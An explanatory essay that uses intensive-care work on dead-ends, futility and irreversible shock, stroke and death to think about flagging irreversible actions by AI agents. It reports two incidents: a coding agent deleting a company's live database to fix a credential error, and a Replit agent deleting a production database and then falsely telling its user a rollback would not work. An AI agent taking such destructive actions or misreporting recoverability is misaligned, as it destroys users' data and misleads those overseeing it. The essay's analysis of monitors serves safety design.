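# Detecting the Point of No Return: What Intensive Care Teaches About Flagging Irreversibility in AI

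## What a point of no return is, and what a warning must do

A point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent a bad outcome. Intensive care doctors look for it because it helps them decide whether to intensify treatment, keep watching, or stop. People who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) have begun to need a similar warning, either that an agent is about to take a step nobody can undo or that a task has already gone wrong beyond repair.

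Suppose a patient has sepsis, which *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* defines as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. She has progressed to septic shock, its severe form. She needs vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, to maintain her blood pressure, and her blood lactate, a marker of tissue short of oxygen, stays high although she has had plenty of fluid. Mortality among such patients often exceeds 40%. Her kidneys have now failed, and her doctors keep raising the vasopressor doses. They want to know whether any treatment can still save her.

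In April 2026 an AI coding agent hit a credential error while doing a routine job in a test environment belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, whose account Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume, and the live database was gone in about nine seconds. Somebody watching just before that command would want to know whether one action, the deletion, could be undone, whereas the doctors' question is about a patient's state, however it came about.

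### States, actions and dead-ends

The precise terms for both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which for the patient includes her blood pressure, lactate and organ function. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state, such as giving a litre of fluid. Each action leads to a new state, and chance usually affects which one. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. The sequence ends in a *terminal state*, here death or discharge.

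A dead-end is a state from which every possible course of action ends badly. Write *A* for the action set, the treatments or moves taken to be available. A state *s* is a dead-end if, for every policy π over *A*,

P(bad outcome | *s*, π) = 1.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) pairs the dead-end with a rescue state, from which at least one policy reaches the good outcome with probability one. No choice helps a patient in a dead-end, but a patient in a rescue state can still die if her doctors choose badly, since the definition guarantees only that a right choice exists at every step. Many states are neither, because chance affects the outcome even under the best treatment.

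A *reward* is a number attached to each step. A *value function* gives the expected total of future rewards under a given policy, starting from a state or from taking a particular action in that state. The optimal value is the value under the best policy. If the reward is −1 for the step into death and 0 for every other step, the value of a state is minus the probability of death. The optimal value is therefore −0.4 when the best treatment still leaves a 40% chance of dying, and −1 at a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues use this reward in dead-end discovery, their method for finding dead-ends in hospital records.

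Many applications also use a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. If a patient were certain to die on the tenth step, a factor of 0.9 would give a value of about −0.39, making a doomed patient look only moderately sick. Fatemi and colleagues therefore set the factor to 1.

Death and discharge are obvious when they happen. Nothing marks the entry into a dead-end, as Fatemi and colleagues point out, and it may come long before the end. They built a small navigation puzzle called Life-Gate to show this. An agent that strays into one region of a grid can wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate", choosing moves all the while, though none of them matters any more. Killian, speaking to MIT News for *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, compared it to driving: every foot of a dead-end road is already the dead end, from the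 turning onwards. (The road has to be one-way for the comparison to hold, since a driver can normally back out.)

The definition applies to the patient's true condition, but doctors and any detector have only measurements of it. Two patients with identical charts may differ in something nobody measured, so that only one of them can still be saved.

### What a dead-end is not

A high-risk state is not necessarily a dead-end. *Nomograms to predict outcome for patients undergoing venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation treatment* puts the mortality of refractory septic shock, which does not respond to standard treatment, at 80–90%, so 10–20% of patients survive a condition that looks hopeless at the bedside. A death rate from past records also reflects the treatment those patients got, whereas a dead-end is defined by the best treatment they could have had.

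The distinction between permanent and irreversible loss comes from the debate over organ donation after the heart has stopped. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* sets out the physician James Bernat's version: a loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore it, and permanent if it will not return by itself and doctors have decided not to try to restore it. Everything irreversible is also permanent, but not the other way round. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* quotes an example from the philosopher Don Marquis. Joe's heart stops, and Fred, a physician standing beside him, could resuscitate him but doesn't, because Joe is a rival. Joe's loss of circulation is permanent, but it was not irreversible. If the two words meant the same thing, Fred could defend himself by saying that resuscitation would not have worked.

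*Futility* is a judgment about a treatment. Five intensive care societies agreed in 2015 to reserve the word for treatment that has no chance of achieving its physiological goal, according to *Perceived potentially inappropriate treatment in the PICU*. They call treatment "potentially inappropriate" when it has some chance of achieving that goal but clinicians object to it on other ethical grounds. One example of strict futility in the *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* is an antibiotic against a microbe known to resist it. The drug is futile even if a different antibiotic would cure the patient. A treatment can also achieve its physiological goal in a dead-end, as when a ventilator raises the blood oxygen of a patient who will die whatever anyone does.

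*Expensive care?* describes an influential definition of futility that counts treatment as quantitatively futile if its chance of success is below 1%, and as qualitatively futile if it would merely preserve unconsciousness or total dependence on intensive care. Critics called both thresholds arbitrary and value-laden. Trauma care can require less certainty that a patient will die. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* mentions a 90% or 95% likelihood of death, and at 90%, one in ten patients whom doctors declare beyond help might have lived.

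Even the 1% figure is hard to establish. If 100 similar patients have all died, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of survival is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 deaths with no survivors, and no finite record can lower it to zero. A model can include a dead-end in the strict sense, a state with no chance of survival, but a hospital can only estimate whether a patient is in one.

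*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the clearest formal treatment of irreversible actions for AI agents. It defines an action as irreversible if, under every policy, at least one of the action's outcomes has no possible way back to the starting state. Other actions are reversible to different degrees. Return may be possible but uncertain, or it may be guaranteed, and even a guaranteed return may have a high cost. In the paper's example, most of a shopping agent's steps cost 1. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart for 1. Undoing a placed order after the goods have shipped costs at least 12, because the return costs 10 and finding the item and adding it to the cart again cost 1 each. The total has no upper limit, because the item may keep going out of stock before the agent can add it.

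An irreversible action is not necessarily a bad one. A surgeon who removes a length of dead bowel cannot put it back, but the operation may save the patient. Paying the right supplier the right amount may also be irreversible and harmless. Inaction can lead to a dead-end too, and a few hours without treatment for an infection can be enough. A detector that flags irreversible actions would flag the operation but miss the delay in treatment.

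### The verdict depends on the action set

Whether a state is a dead-end depends on all the policies that could be followed from it, and the available actions determine those policies. The same patient, in the same condition, can therefore be in a dead-end under one set of actions but not under another. Suppose our patient's infection comes from a hole in her bowel, and her heart has begun to fail. The numbers in this example are invented.

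| Available actions | Lowest achievable probability of death | Dead-end? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids and drugs | 100% | Yes |
| Fluids, drugs and surgery | 70% | No |
| Fluids, drugs, surgery and an artificial heart and lung | 40% | No |

Adding an action to the list can lower these figures but never raise them, because every policy possible with the shorter list is still possible with the longer one. An added action can therefore remove a dead-end but never create one, while taking an action away can create one. If a small hospital has no surgeon but does have an ambulance, the list should include transfer to another hospital.

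Venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (VA-ECMO) acts as an artificial heart and lung. It draws blood from a large vein, adds oxygen and pumps it back into an artery. *Septic Cardiomyopathy* describes a retrospective study of 82 patients with septic shock and failing hearts whom drugs and fluids had not stabilised. At 90 days, 60% of those on VA-ECMO were alive, against 25% of those without it. For the patients who survived without it, "refractory" did not mean unrecoverable, even with fewer treatments.

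The machine's own contribution is less certain. *Venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation as mechanical circulatory support in adult septic shock* pooled 14 observational studies with 468 patients and found that 36.4% survived. Survival was 62% among patients whose heart's main chamber ejected less than a fifth of its blood with each beat and 32% among those whose heart pumped better, which fits the idea that the machine helps most when the heart itself has failed. But the patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, and doctors tend to offer it to people they think they can save. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) found no randomised trials. It advises against VA-ECMO when the heart is not failing and makes no recommendation either way when it is.

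Judging that a patient is past saving can determine which treatments the patient gets. EOLIA, a randomised trial with 249 patients, tested a related machine that replaces only the lungs in severe lung failure. *Oxygen administration for patients with ARDS* reports that 35% of the patients assigned to the machine had died after 60 days, against 46% of the control group, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.09). Doctors gave 35 control patients the machine anyway, as a last resort. The rules in *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation* allowed this only if the doctor believed that the patient did not have irreversible failure of several organs. Control patients whose doctors judged such failure irreversible therefore could not get the treatment that might have shown the judgement to be wrong.

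What should count as "available"? The intensive care physician Sam Shemie has argued that whether circulation can be restored depends on where the heart stopped, which treatments are at hand, which of them doctors use, and how far they decided beforehand to go. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* objects that this makes a person's present state depend on a future event. The objection seems right about decisions but not about equipment. If no machine is within reach, that already limits the patient's prospects. If the machine is in the next room and the team has chosen not to use it, the loss is permanent in Bernat's sense, but calling it irreversible would excuse Fred again.

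In software, too, whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) judge reversibility by the means of recovery available to whoever is acting. They treat severity separately, since a harm that someone can repair may still be serious. In the PocketOS case, the agent sent its deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Deletion by that route was immediate, with "no way to undo it", as Railway's Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The ordinary backups also appeared to be gone, and Tom's Hardware reported that early messages from Railway pointed to a total loss. But Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of his contacting PocketOS's founder. The deletion was irreversible for the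 agent and its user, but PocketOS could recover because Railway was able to reverse it.

### Counting a flag's errors

A flag is a warning from a test, rule or model that a state is or may soon be unrecoverable, or that an action is irreversible. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are unrecoverable, and that a flag meant to identify them is raised for 80 of the 100 and for 45 of the other 900. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it catches, is 80%. The 45 are *false positives*, patients who recover or would have recovered had treatment continued. The false positive rate is 45 in 900, or 5%.

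A doctor at the bedside needs a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who are truly unrecoverable. Here it is 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags are wrong, although the test wrongly flags only one recoverable patient in twenty. The predictive value falls as the condition gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are unrecoverable, the same test yields 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, a predictive value of roughly 14%. A monitor has the same problem when it watches an AI agent that takes thousands of harmless steps for every ruinous one.

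### Two uses of a flag

People can take a flag as a reason to act now, while there is still time, or as a reason to stop, because nothing will help. Much confusion about what counts as a good warning comes from mixing these opposite uses.

A warning meant to prompt action must come early. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (Grigorescu, Azamfirei and colleagues, 2026) describes early instability as a window in which treatment may still reverse the decline. Even a perfect detector of dead-ends would be useless for this purpose, since each alarm would by definition come too late. The states worth flagging are those just before a dead-end, which may offer the last chance to act, as Fatemi and colleagues note about Life-Gate.

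A flag used to decide when to stop should go up only inside the dead-end. The same patient can therefore be evidence for a flag in one use and against it in the other. Suppose the flag goes up, doctors intervene and the patient recovers. If the flag was meant to justify stopping, it was a false positive, because she was not in a dead-end. If it was meant to prompt action, it may have saved her life, or it may have been a false alarm about someone who would have recovered anyway, and we can't tell which from her record alone.

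The two errors also have different consequences. A needless call to act often leads only to a second look at the patient or an interruption for the person supervising an agent, but it can do harm. In the early hours of severe sepsis, too much intravenous fluid can raise the risk of death, according to MIT News. Missing a necessary call delays the response. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* links delays in diagnosis, antibiotics and resuscitation to more deaths, though patients treated late may also differ in other ways, such as how sick they are. When a database is at risk, there may be only nine seconds to intervene.

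When the flag is grounds to stop, a false positive can lead doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from someone who would have lived, and her death then makes the flag look correct. A miss means the patient endures days of burdensome treatment that cannot work, using a bed or blood that another patient needed. In software, a false positive means giving up on data that still exist. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Had he believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered. A miss leaves the agent working on something that can no longer succeed, and Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to carry on, sometimes making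 things worse.

The two thresholds can be far apart. If missing a patient in danger is nine times as bad as a needless alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If wrongly stopping treatment is 99 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, treatment should continue unless the chance that the patient is unrecoverable exceeds 99%. These ratios are debatable, but only very strange ones would make a single threshold suit both decisions. Fatemi and colleagues intend their flags only for raising alarms. They write that doctors should never use the flags in isolation to exclude a patient from treatment, and that even a red flag, their most serious, does not establish a dead-end in the mathematical sense.

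## How medicine tests for irreversibility in shock, trauma, stroke and death

Doctors were looking for the point of no return long before they had computer models to help. They can't observe it directly, so they infer that damage is beyond repair from something they can measure, such as a drug dose, the number of blood units given or the blood flow through the brain. Some of these inferences turned out to be wrong, and sometimes doctors found this out only by giving a treatment that the test implied was pointless.

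### Shock

Much of the early work on "irreversible" shock involved bleeding dogs. In *Traumatic Shock. X. The Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*, Frank, Seligman and Fine (1945) looked for treatments that could save an animal when returning its lost blood no longer could. They drained blood until the arterial pressure dropped to 30 mm of mercury, kept it between 30 and 50 for one to five hours, and then tried small transfusions. If the pressure hardly responded, they guessed that transfusion could no longer save the dog, and tested this by returning all the remaining blood. They excluded dogs that recovered or kept their pressure above 80 for more than three or four hours, as well as dogs in too poor a condition for their pressure to rise properly. They considered a dog's shock irreversible if its pressure rose with the transfusion and later fell to 70 or less.

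Frank and colleagues mostly described the state they had identified as "irreversible to transfusion", not simply "irreversible". Transfusion was their only treatment, and they could identify the state only after transfusion had failed. They wanted an earlier sign but had none they trusted. Other researchers had proposed a cut-off based on the blood's remaining capacity to neutralise acid, but Frank and colleagues found dogs on the safe side of it that transfusion could not save. Critics complained that some animals were "10 per cent dead" and others "90 per cent dead" when their blood was returned. Frank and colleagues more or less conceded this, but replied that nobody had a measurement that could tell the animals apart.

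They then treated about 75 dogs with a dozen fluids and drugs, from salt solution to compounds that narrow blood vessels. One dog, which received the blood protein albumin in a solution of salts and sugar, recovered completely. With only one such case, we can't tell whether the albumin saved it or whether it would have recovered anyway after a temporary decline.

Two years later, Seligman, Frank and Fine (1947) added a treatment to the list in *Traumatic Shock. XIV. The Successful Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*. They let dogs relapse in the same way, then connected each one to a healthy donor dog, whose arterial blood flowed into the sick dog's splenic vein and from there to its liver. Eight of nine survived for at least a day, and three were still in good health a week later, when the experimenters killed them. Nine control dogs received the donor's blood through a leg vein instead. Seven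 died within 12 hours, and the longest survivor lived about a day.

The control dogs also benefited from a donor's kidneys and blood sugar, so the blood supply to the liver probably made the difference. The experiment was small and not randomised, since a blocked splenic vein put some dogs in the control group. The survivors received no aftercare or precautions against infection, and five of the eight died within about three days. Even so, when the liver had a blood supply, dogs often survived for a while after a relapse that was almost always fatal in 1945.

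Lactate fell by a similar amount in both groups, and Seligman and colleagues concluded that it bore no relation to the outcome. That conclusion may be too strong, because a healthy donor would clear lactate from the shared blood whether or not the sick dog was recovering. But if so, the treatment corrected lactate in dogs that were still dying, which is a problem for anyone who uses lactate to judge whether recovery is possible.

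Later researchers kept looking for the moment of onset. *Irreversible hemorrhagic shock in dogs*, from 1961, timed changes in the body relative to the point at which a bled dog first needs some blood returned to maintain its blood pressure. Blood sugar generally peaked at or shortly before that point. The earliest visible changes in the liver's mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, had usually appeared by then, and clotting slowed afterwards. These findings show that several things go wrong at about the same time as the circulation becomes unstable, but they don't show whether the dog could still have recovered at that point.

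Current accounts of the mechanism suggest why a sharp marker is so hard to find. Blood loss cuts the delivery of oxygen, and cells switch to a less efficient way of making energy, which produces lactate and acid. According to *Hemorrhagic Shock and Mitochondria*, the cells' energy stores then fall, the mitochondria fail, pores open in their membranes, and the cells die. Meanwhile, cold, acidity and poor clotting make one another worse, a combination that *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Hemorrhagic Shock* calls the lethal triad. These loops could keep a patient declining even after the lost blood is replaced. They also run at different speeds in different organs, so there may be no single moment when shock becomes irreversible throughout the body.

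Doctors treating septic shock now tend to say "refractory", and until this year they had no agreed meaning for it. ESICM's *Clinical criteria for the definition of refractory septic shock* (2026) presents the first consensus definition, which the European intensive care society produced with its American counterpart. A panel of 56 experts from 22 countries voted over five rounds. Under their definition, a patient in septic shock is refractory if

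- lactate stays high, or colour is slow to return to pressed skin (the capillary refill time), or both;
- more fluid does not help;
- the vasopressor dose is equivalent to more than 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute.

Doctors should also examine the patient with ultrasound if they suspect a second cause of shock, such as a failing heart.

Amro and Rimawi (2026) point out in *When Does Septic Shock Become Refractory?* that the dose threshold reflects expert agreement, not a proven biological turning point. The panel split between lactate cut-offs of 2 and 4 millimoles per litre, and in the end set no cut-off. It left out blood pressure because vasopressors can restore normal pressure while the tissues still get too little blood. It also did not agree on how long the shock must last. Although "refractory" sounds much like "irreversible", Rahmel, Siegler and colleagues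 (2026), in *The evolution of sepsis care*, want doctors to treat the label as a prompt to reassess the patient and consider further treatment, including an artificial heart and lung in selected cases.

A few months later, *Persistent tissue hypoperfusion improves risk stratification beyond vasopressor dose* (2026) tested the main criteria on 1,363 patients from an earlier trial, six hours into their treatment. It left out the fluid and ultrasound criteria.

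| Criteria met at six hours | Patients | Died within 28 days | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor dose above 0.5 | 188 | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Dose, plus slow refill or lactate that was not falling | 124 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Dose, plus both | 53 | 73.6% | 26.4% |

Even among the 53 patients who met the strictest criteria, 14 were alive after four weeks. Of the 349 patients who died, 310 did not meet those criteria, which gives a sensitivity of 11%. The criteria therefore don't separate patients who can live from patients who can't, though they may well be useful for choosing patients for a trial of a new rescue treatment. Nobody knows how many of the 39 patients who met the criteria and died would have lived with a treatment they did not get.

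### Trauma

Trauma teams have a more pressing reason to want a stopping rule. A patient who is bleeding to death can use up blood that somebody else needs, and American hospitals have been short of it since the pandemic. The obvious measure is the number of units a patient has received, in total or per hour. The reasoning is that if someone needs blood that fast, nobody will be able to bring the bleeding under control. Researchers test a proposed cut-off by checking old records for patients who exceeded it and survived.

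Thomas, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Heterogeneous Definitions of Massive Transfusion*, reviewed the proposed cut-offs and concluded that none identifies patients who are certain to die, because some patients survive even very large volumes given very quickly. "Massive transfusion" traditionally meant at least ten units of red cells in a day, but newer definitions include four units in an hour. Some studies count only red cells, while others add plasma, platelets or whole blood. One scoring system counts a unit of whole blood as three, whereas Thomas and colleagues would count it as one, so ten units of whole blood score either 30 or 10.

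Even with an agreed unit, the count would still partly reflect the hospital's supply and the doctors' decisions. A patient reaches 40 units only if the hospital has 40 units and the doctors keep going. The same count can also have different causes. One patient may have a single torn artery that a surgeon is about to tie off, while another is bleeding from everywhere because the blood no longer clots. *Markers of Futile Resuscitation in Traumatic Hemorrhage* opens with a question trauma doctors ask: "Are they bleeding because they are dying, or dying because they are bleeding?"

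More recent rules therefore add other signs. The STOP criteria (Suspension of Transfusion and Other Procedures), which apply to patients over 15, use lactate, blood pressure, level of consciousness, whether the heart has stopped and restarted, and how much of a test clot dissolves within 30 minutes. Thomas and colleagues report that STOP has a positive predictive value of 100%. A rule that ends treatment should aim for that value, but here too the figure's reliability depends on the number of deaths it is based on.

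The Futility of Resuscitation Measure (FoRM) gives patients aged 60 and over points for factors such as age, frailty, cardiac arrest, severe head injury and the red cells transfused in the first four hours. Patients who score above 20 have a less than 5% chance of survival. Its accuracy is measured as the chance that it ranks a random patient whose resuscitation fails above one whose resuscitation succeeds, so guessing would give 0.5. FoRM's accuracy was 0.86 in the patients used to build it and 0.76 in new ones. Such a drop is common when a rule is used on patients it was not fitted to.

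Thomas and colleagues suggest using STOP first and then, for older patients who don't meet it, considering a declaration of futility if FoRM exceeds 20. They present this scheme as theoretical and still in need of testing. It also seems to fall short of their aim of a rule with no false positives, since a survival chance of just under 5% means that almost one in twenty patients whose care was declared futile could have lived.

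Sedation and paralysing drugs interfere with the consciousness score in patients on a ventilator, and laboratory results may arrive too late to help. Few hospitals have a written rule. Thomas, Waxman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 800 American hospitals and blood centres for *Prevalence of Futility Protocols for Severely Bleeding Trauma Patients*. Of the 213 that answered, 23 had a futility protocol for trauma. The most common marker was a clotting test, used in 14 protocols, while seven used the amount of red cells transfused. No marker appeared in all 23, so two hospitals could easily reach different verdicts on the same patient. Eight protocols included a "time-out", a pause in which the team decides together whether to go on.

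The survey also found that 26% of institutions with a protocol had run so short of blood in the past year that they limited it for other patients, against 8% of those without one. Its authors think that shortages push hospitals into writing protocols, which seems plausible, though a survey can't establish it. If so, where a hospital draws the line depends partly on how much blood it has. Running out of blood shrinks the action set, whereas keeping blood back for someone else is a decision about priorities.

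Treatment has also changed. The American College of Surgeons' guidelines list transfusion cut-offs that may signal futility, but those cut-offs reflect what resuscitation could achieve before hospitals widely adopted whole blood and the balanced mix of red cells, plasma and platelets that trauma teams now use.

### Stroke

In stroke, doctors use scans to try to distinguish dead brain tissue from tissue they may still be able to save. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, some tissue, called the *core*, soon dies. The tissue around it, called the *penumbra*, is short of blood but still alive, and it may survive if doctors reopen the artery in time. A CT perfusion scan follows an injected dye through the brain and calculates, for each small volume of tissue, how much blood flows through it and how late the dye arrives. Software then marks tissue as core where the flow is below a set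 fraction of normal. *Computed tomography perfusion ischemic core underestimation* (Busto, Scola and Fainardi, 2023) describes a case in which that fraction was 40% and tissue counted as short of blood if the dye's delay exceeded six seconds.

*Ct-Perfusion Absolute Ghost Infarct Core Is a Rare Phenomenon* explains that doctors use the size of the core to decide who can have the clot removed between 6 and 24 hours after the stroke began. If a scan overstates that size, they may wrongly rule out the treatment.

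Researchers can check the scan by imaging the patient again after treatment and measuring the *infarct*, the tissue that actually died. Sometimes the infarct is much smaller than the core on the first scan. If the difference exceeds 10 millilitres, they call the missing part a "ghost core". *The Role of CT Perfusion* describes a study of 123 patients in which ghost cores tended to occur in those who were treated quickly.

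MRI can also overestimate how much brain tissue is beyond saving. *Overestimation of ischemic core on baseline MRI in acute stroke* found these "ghost cores" in 6 of 156 patients (3.8%). All six were scanned less than two hours after they were last known to be well, and all had their clots removed.

| Age | Minutes from last known well to scan | Core on first scan (mL) | Final infarct (mL) | Reduction |
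|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 74 | 90 | 31.5 | 65% |
| 43 | 115 | 92 | 67 | 27% |
| 69 | 57 | 184 | 140 | 24% |
| 35 | 81 | 15 | 4.5 | 70% |
| 60 | 53 | 273 | 104.7 | 62% |
| 68 | 41 | 110 | 22.8 | 79% |

On the first scan, the 60-year-old man appeared to have lost more than 250 millilitres of brain tissue, but about 168 millilitres of that survived. He was left with an infarct of 105 millilitres, which is still a large stroke. A doctor who took the first figure literally might have thought there was little left to save.

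This is probably because CT perfusion measures blood flow at one moment, whereas brain tissue dies when flow stays too low for some time. An early scan can show almost no flow in tissue that is still alive. *Ct-Perfusion Absolute Ghost Infarct Core* reports a link with poor collaterals, the back-up vessels that bring some blood around a blockage. That would fit this explanation, because flow drops very low straight away where collaterals are poor. MRI usually detects the core from the restricted movement of water in swollen cells, which is a more direct sign of damage, but some of those cells can evidently recover.

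The same cause can produce the opposite error. Busto and colleagues describe an 82-year-old man whose plain CT scan already showed a large area of damage. By the time he had a perfusion scan three and a half hours later, the artery had partly reopened by itself. Blood was flowing again through dead tissue, and the software reported a core of only 3.8 millilitres and 108.5 millilitres of salvageable tissue. The type of tissue also matters. *The Role of CT Perfusion* covers a study of 43 patients in which a single threshold for the whole brain overstated the damage in white matter and understated it in grey matter.

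Doctors can detect a ghost core only if they reopen the artery. If they decide not to because the scan shows a large core, the tissue probably dies, and the follow-up scan seems to confirm the first one. The 3.8% therefore applies only to treated patients, and nobody can calculate the figure for those left untreated.

### Death after the heart stops

In the United States, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1981, requires *irreversible* cessation of circulation and breathing. In practice, doctors use permanence, the weaker standard in Bernat's distinction. *International guideline development for the determination of death*, from 2014, sets out the sequence for a patient who will not be resuscitated. After circulation and breathing stop, doctors wait two to five minutes, an interval based on expert consensus, until they no longer expect a spontaneous restart. They may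 then declare death.

So doctors measure a few minutes without circulation and infer that it will not resume unaided. They cannot infer that resuscitation would fail, and often it wouldn't. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* cites a Spanish study of cardiac arrests inside and outside hospital. When cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) began after 4 to 10 minutes, 61% of patients died before discharge, compared with 81% after 10 to 20 minutes and all of them after more than 20. Almost two in five patients in the first group therefore survived a delay about as long as the wait before doctors declare death, or longer. The patients in the guideline are different, since many are already dying when doctors withdraw treatment, so these survival rates don't apply to them. But the study does show that five minutes without circulation is not in itself a point of no return.

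The usual defence of permanence relies on conditions about both the patient's body and the people around it. *Donation after brain circulation determination of death* lists bodily conditions, such as that the chance of a spontaneous restart has passed. It also requires that nobody will try to restore the circulation and that there are social reasons to declare death sooner rather than later. A blood pressure monitor can help only with the bodily conditions.

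The claim that the heart will not restart by itself is at least testable. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, from 2018, reports that none of 73 organ donors whose treatment had been withdrawn had a spontaneous restart during a five-minute watch. In a pilot study of deaths in intensive care, no restart came later than 89 seconds. These results are reassuring but limited. With no restarts in 73 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, and according to the 2017 paper on donation, the minimum safe wait is unknown. In some patients, the heart's electrical activity continued for more than half an hour without circulation, so a doctor who watched only the electrical trace would wait far too long.

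Declaring death after failed CPR, by contrast, has produced clear false positives. *Autoresuscitation (Lazarus phenomenon) after termination of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* collected 65 cases, from articles published between 1982 and 2018, in which signs of life returned after staff had stopped CPR and declared the patient dead. Eighteen of the patients recovered fully. We can't tell from these cases how common such errors are, because nobody counted all the patients who stayed dead. The share who recovered may also be inflated, since doctors are more likely to write up a remarkable recovery than a pulse that came back for an hour.

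Part of the explanation seems to be that teams stop too soon. The heart can go still briefly after an electric shock and then start again, so the review advises against giving up straight after a shock that appears to have failed. If the heart shows no electrical activity and there is no treatable cause, it recommends at least 20 minutes of CPR. What staff should do after they stop is less settled. Pasierski, Kleger and Imboden (2023), in *Do we need standardized management after termination-of-resuscitation attempts?*, describe a 67-year-old woman whose circulation returned, and note that there is no standard procedure for that period. A few more minutes of monitoring would cost little. (Patients whose hearts restart but who stay in a coma pose a separate problem of prognosis.)

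### Early warning scores

Hospitals also use early warning scores, which can look similar to tests for irreversibility. These scores add points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse, low blood pressure or rapid breathing, and a high total brings a nurse or doctor to the bedside. Rahmel and colleagues report that the 2026 international sepsis guideline lists four such tools as preferred for screening, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and NEWS2, but describes none of them as optimal. NEWS2 currently looks the most reliable. Grigorescu and colleagues rate the predictive performance of a related score, MEWS, as only moderate for failing lungs. They also criticise SOFA and APACHE, which intensive care units use to grade severity, because a single reading does not show how a patient's condition is changing.

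Machine learning has extended the warning time. Grigorescu and colleagues describe models that predict unstable circulation up to 24 hours before it becomes obvious, and another that forecasts blood pressure and heart rate an hour ahead. All of these models predict deterioration, but none estimates whether treatment could reverse it.

The score measures only how far a patient is from normal. It takes no account of treatment, except for extra oxygen in some versions. A higher score goes with a higher risk of death on average, but even a very high one doesn't mean the patient is beyond help. Someone with a severe allergic reaction can have a very high score and be sitting up half an hour after an injection of adrenaline, while someone with an untreatable cancer may score close to normal for weeks.

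Early warning scores are much easier to check than claims of irreversibility. If a score predicts that a patient will get worse within a day, staff can see by the next day whether that happened, although treatment may have prevented the decline. A claim of irreversibility also covers treatments nobody tried. Frank and colleagues' dogs had not responded to the only treatment in the definition, but another treatment, which used a second dog and rubber tubing, kept most animals in that state alive for at least another day.

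## How doctors predict that a comatose patient will not recover after cardiac arrest

Restarting the heart does not always wake the patient. Brain cells use up their energy stores after two to four minutes without blood, as *The neurological phoenix* (Kortli and Nasa, 2026) explains, and the injury continues to develop for days after circulation returns. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux et al., 2026) reports that about 80% of resuscitated patients are comatose when they reach intensive care, and nearly half of the survivors are still unconscious after 72 hours.

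Some patients who are comatose after cardiac arrest wake up and live independently. Others die of their brain injury. According to Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, most of those deaths follow a decision to withdraw life-sustaining therapy. Only a minority of the patients who die are brain dead, meaning they have irreversibly lost all brain function. If doctors wrongly predict a poor outcome, they can therefore withdraw treatment from a patient who would have recovered.

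The European procedure for making this prediction has become stricter. *Translational approach to assess brain injury after cardiac arrest in preclinical models* (Motta, Cerrato and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the 2015 version was the first to combine several kinds of evidence, but that one strong sign could still be enough. That sign could be missing eye reflexes or a missing brain response to a nerve stimulus. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2021* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2021) raised the requirement to two signs. The 2025 update kept that rule, which the Resuscitation Council UK also follows, but changed who enters the procedure and what happens to patients with fewer than two signs.

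Most studies use a five-point scale and count severe disability (dependence on others for daily life), a vegetative state and death as a "poor outcome". The review behind the 2021 version covered 94 studies and 30,200 patients, according to the European Resuscitation Council's *Post Resus Infographics* (2021), and 90 of the 94 used this definition. Until 2006, most researchers counted severe disability as a good outcome. Some people would want to live with severe disability, so Nolan and colleagues tell doctors to keep the prognosis separate from the decision to withdraw treatment, which should also take account of the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes.

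### Before the signs count

Doctors first check how the patient moves, using the motor part of the Glasgow Coma Scale. A patient scores 6 for obeying commands, 5 for reaching towards a painful stimulus, 4 for pulling away from it, 3 for abnormal bending, 2 for stiff extension and 1 for no movement. The 2021 version of the prediction procedure covered only patients who scored 3 or less. Since 2025, it has covered everyone who scores below 6.

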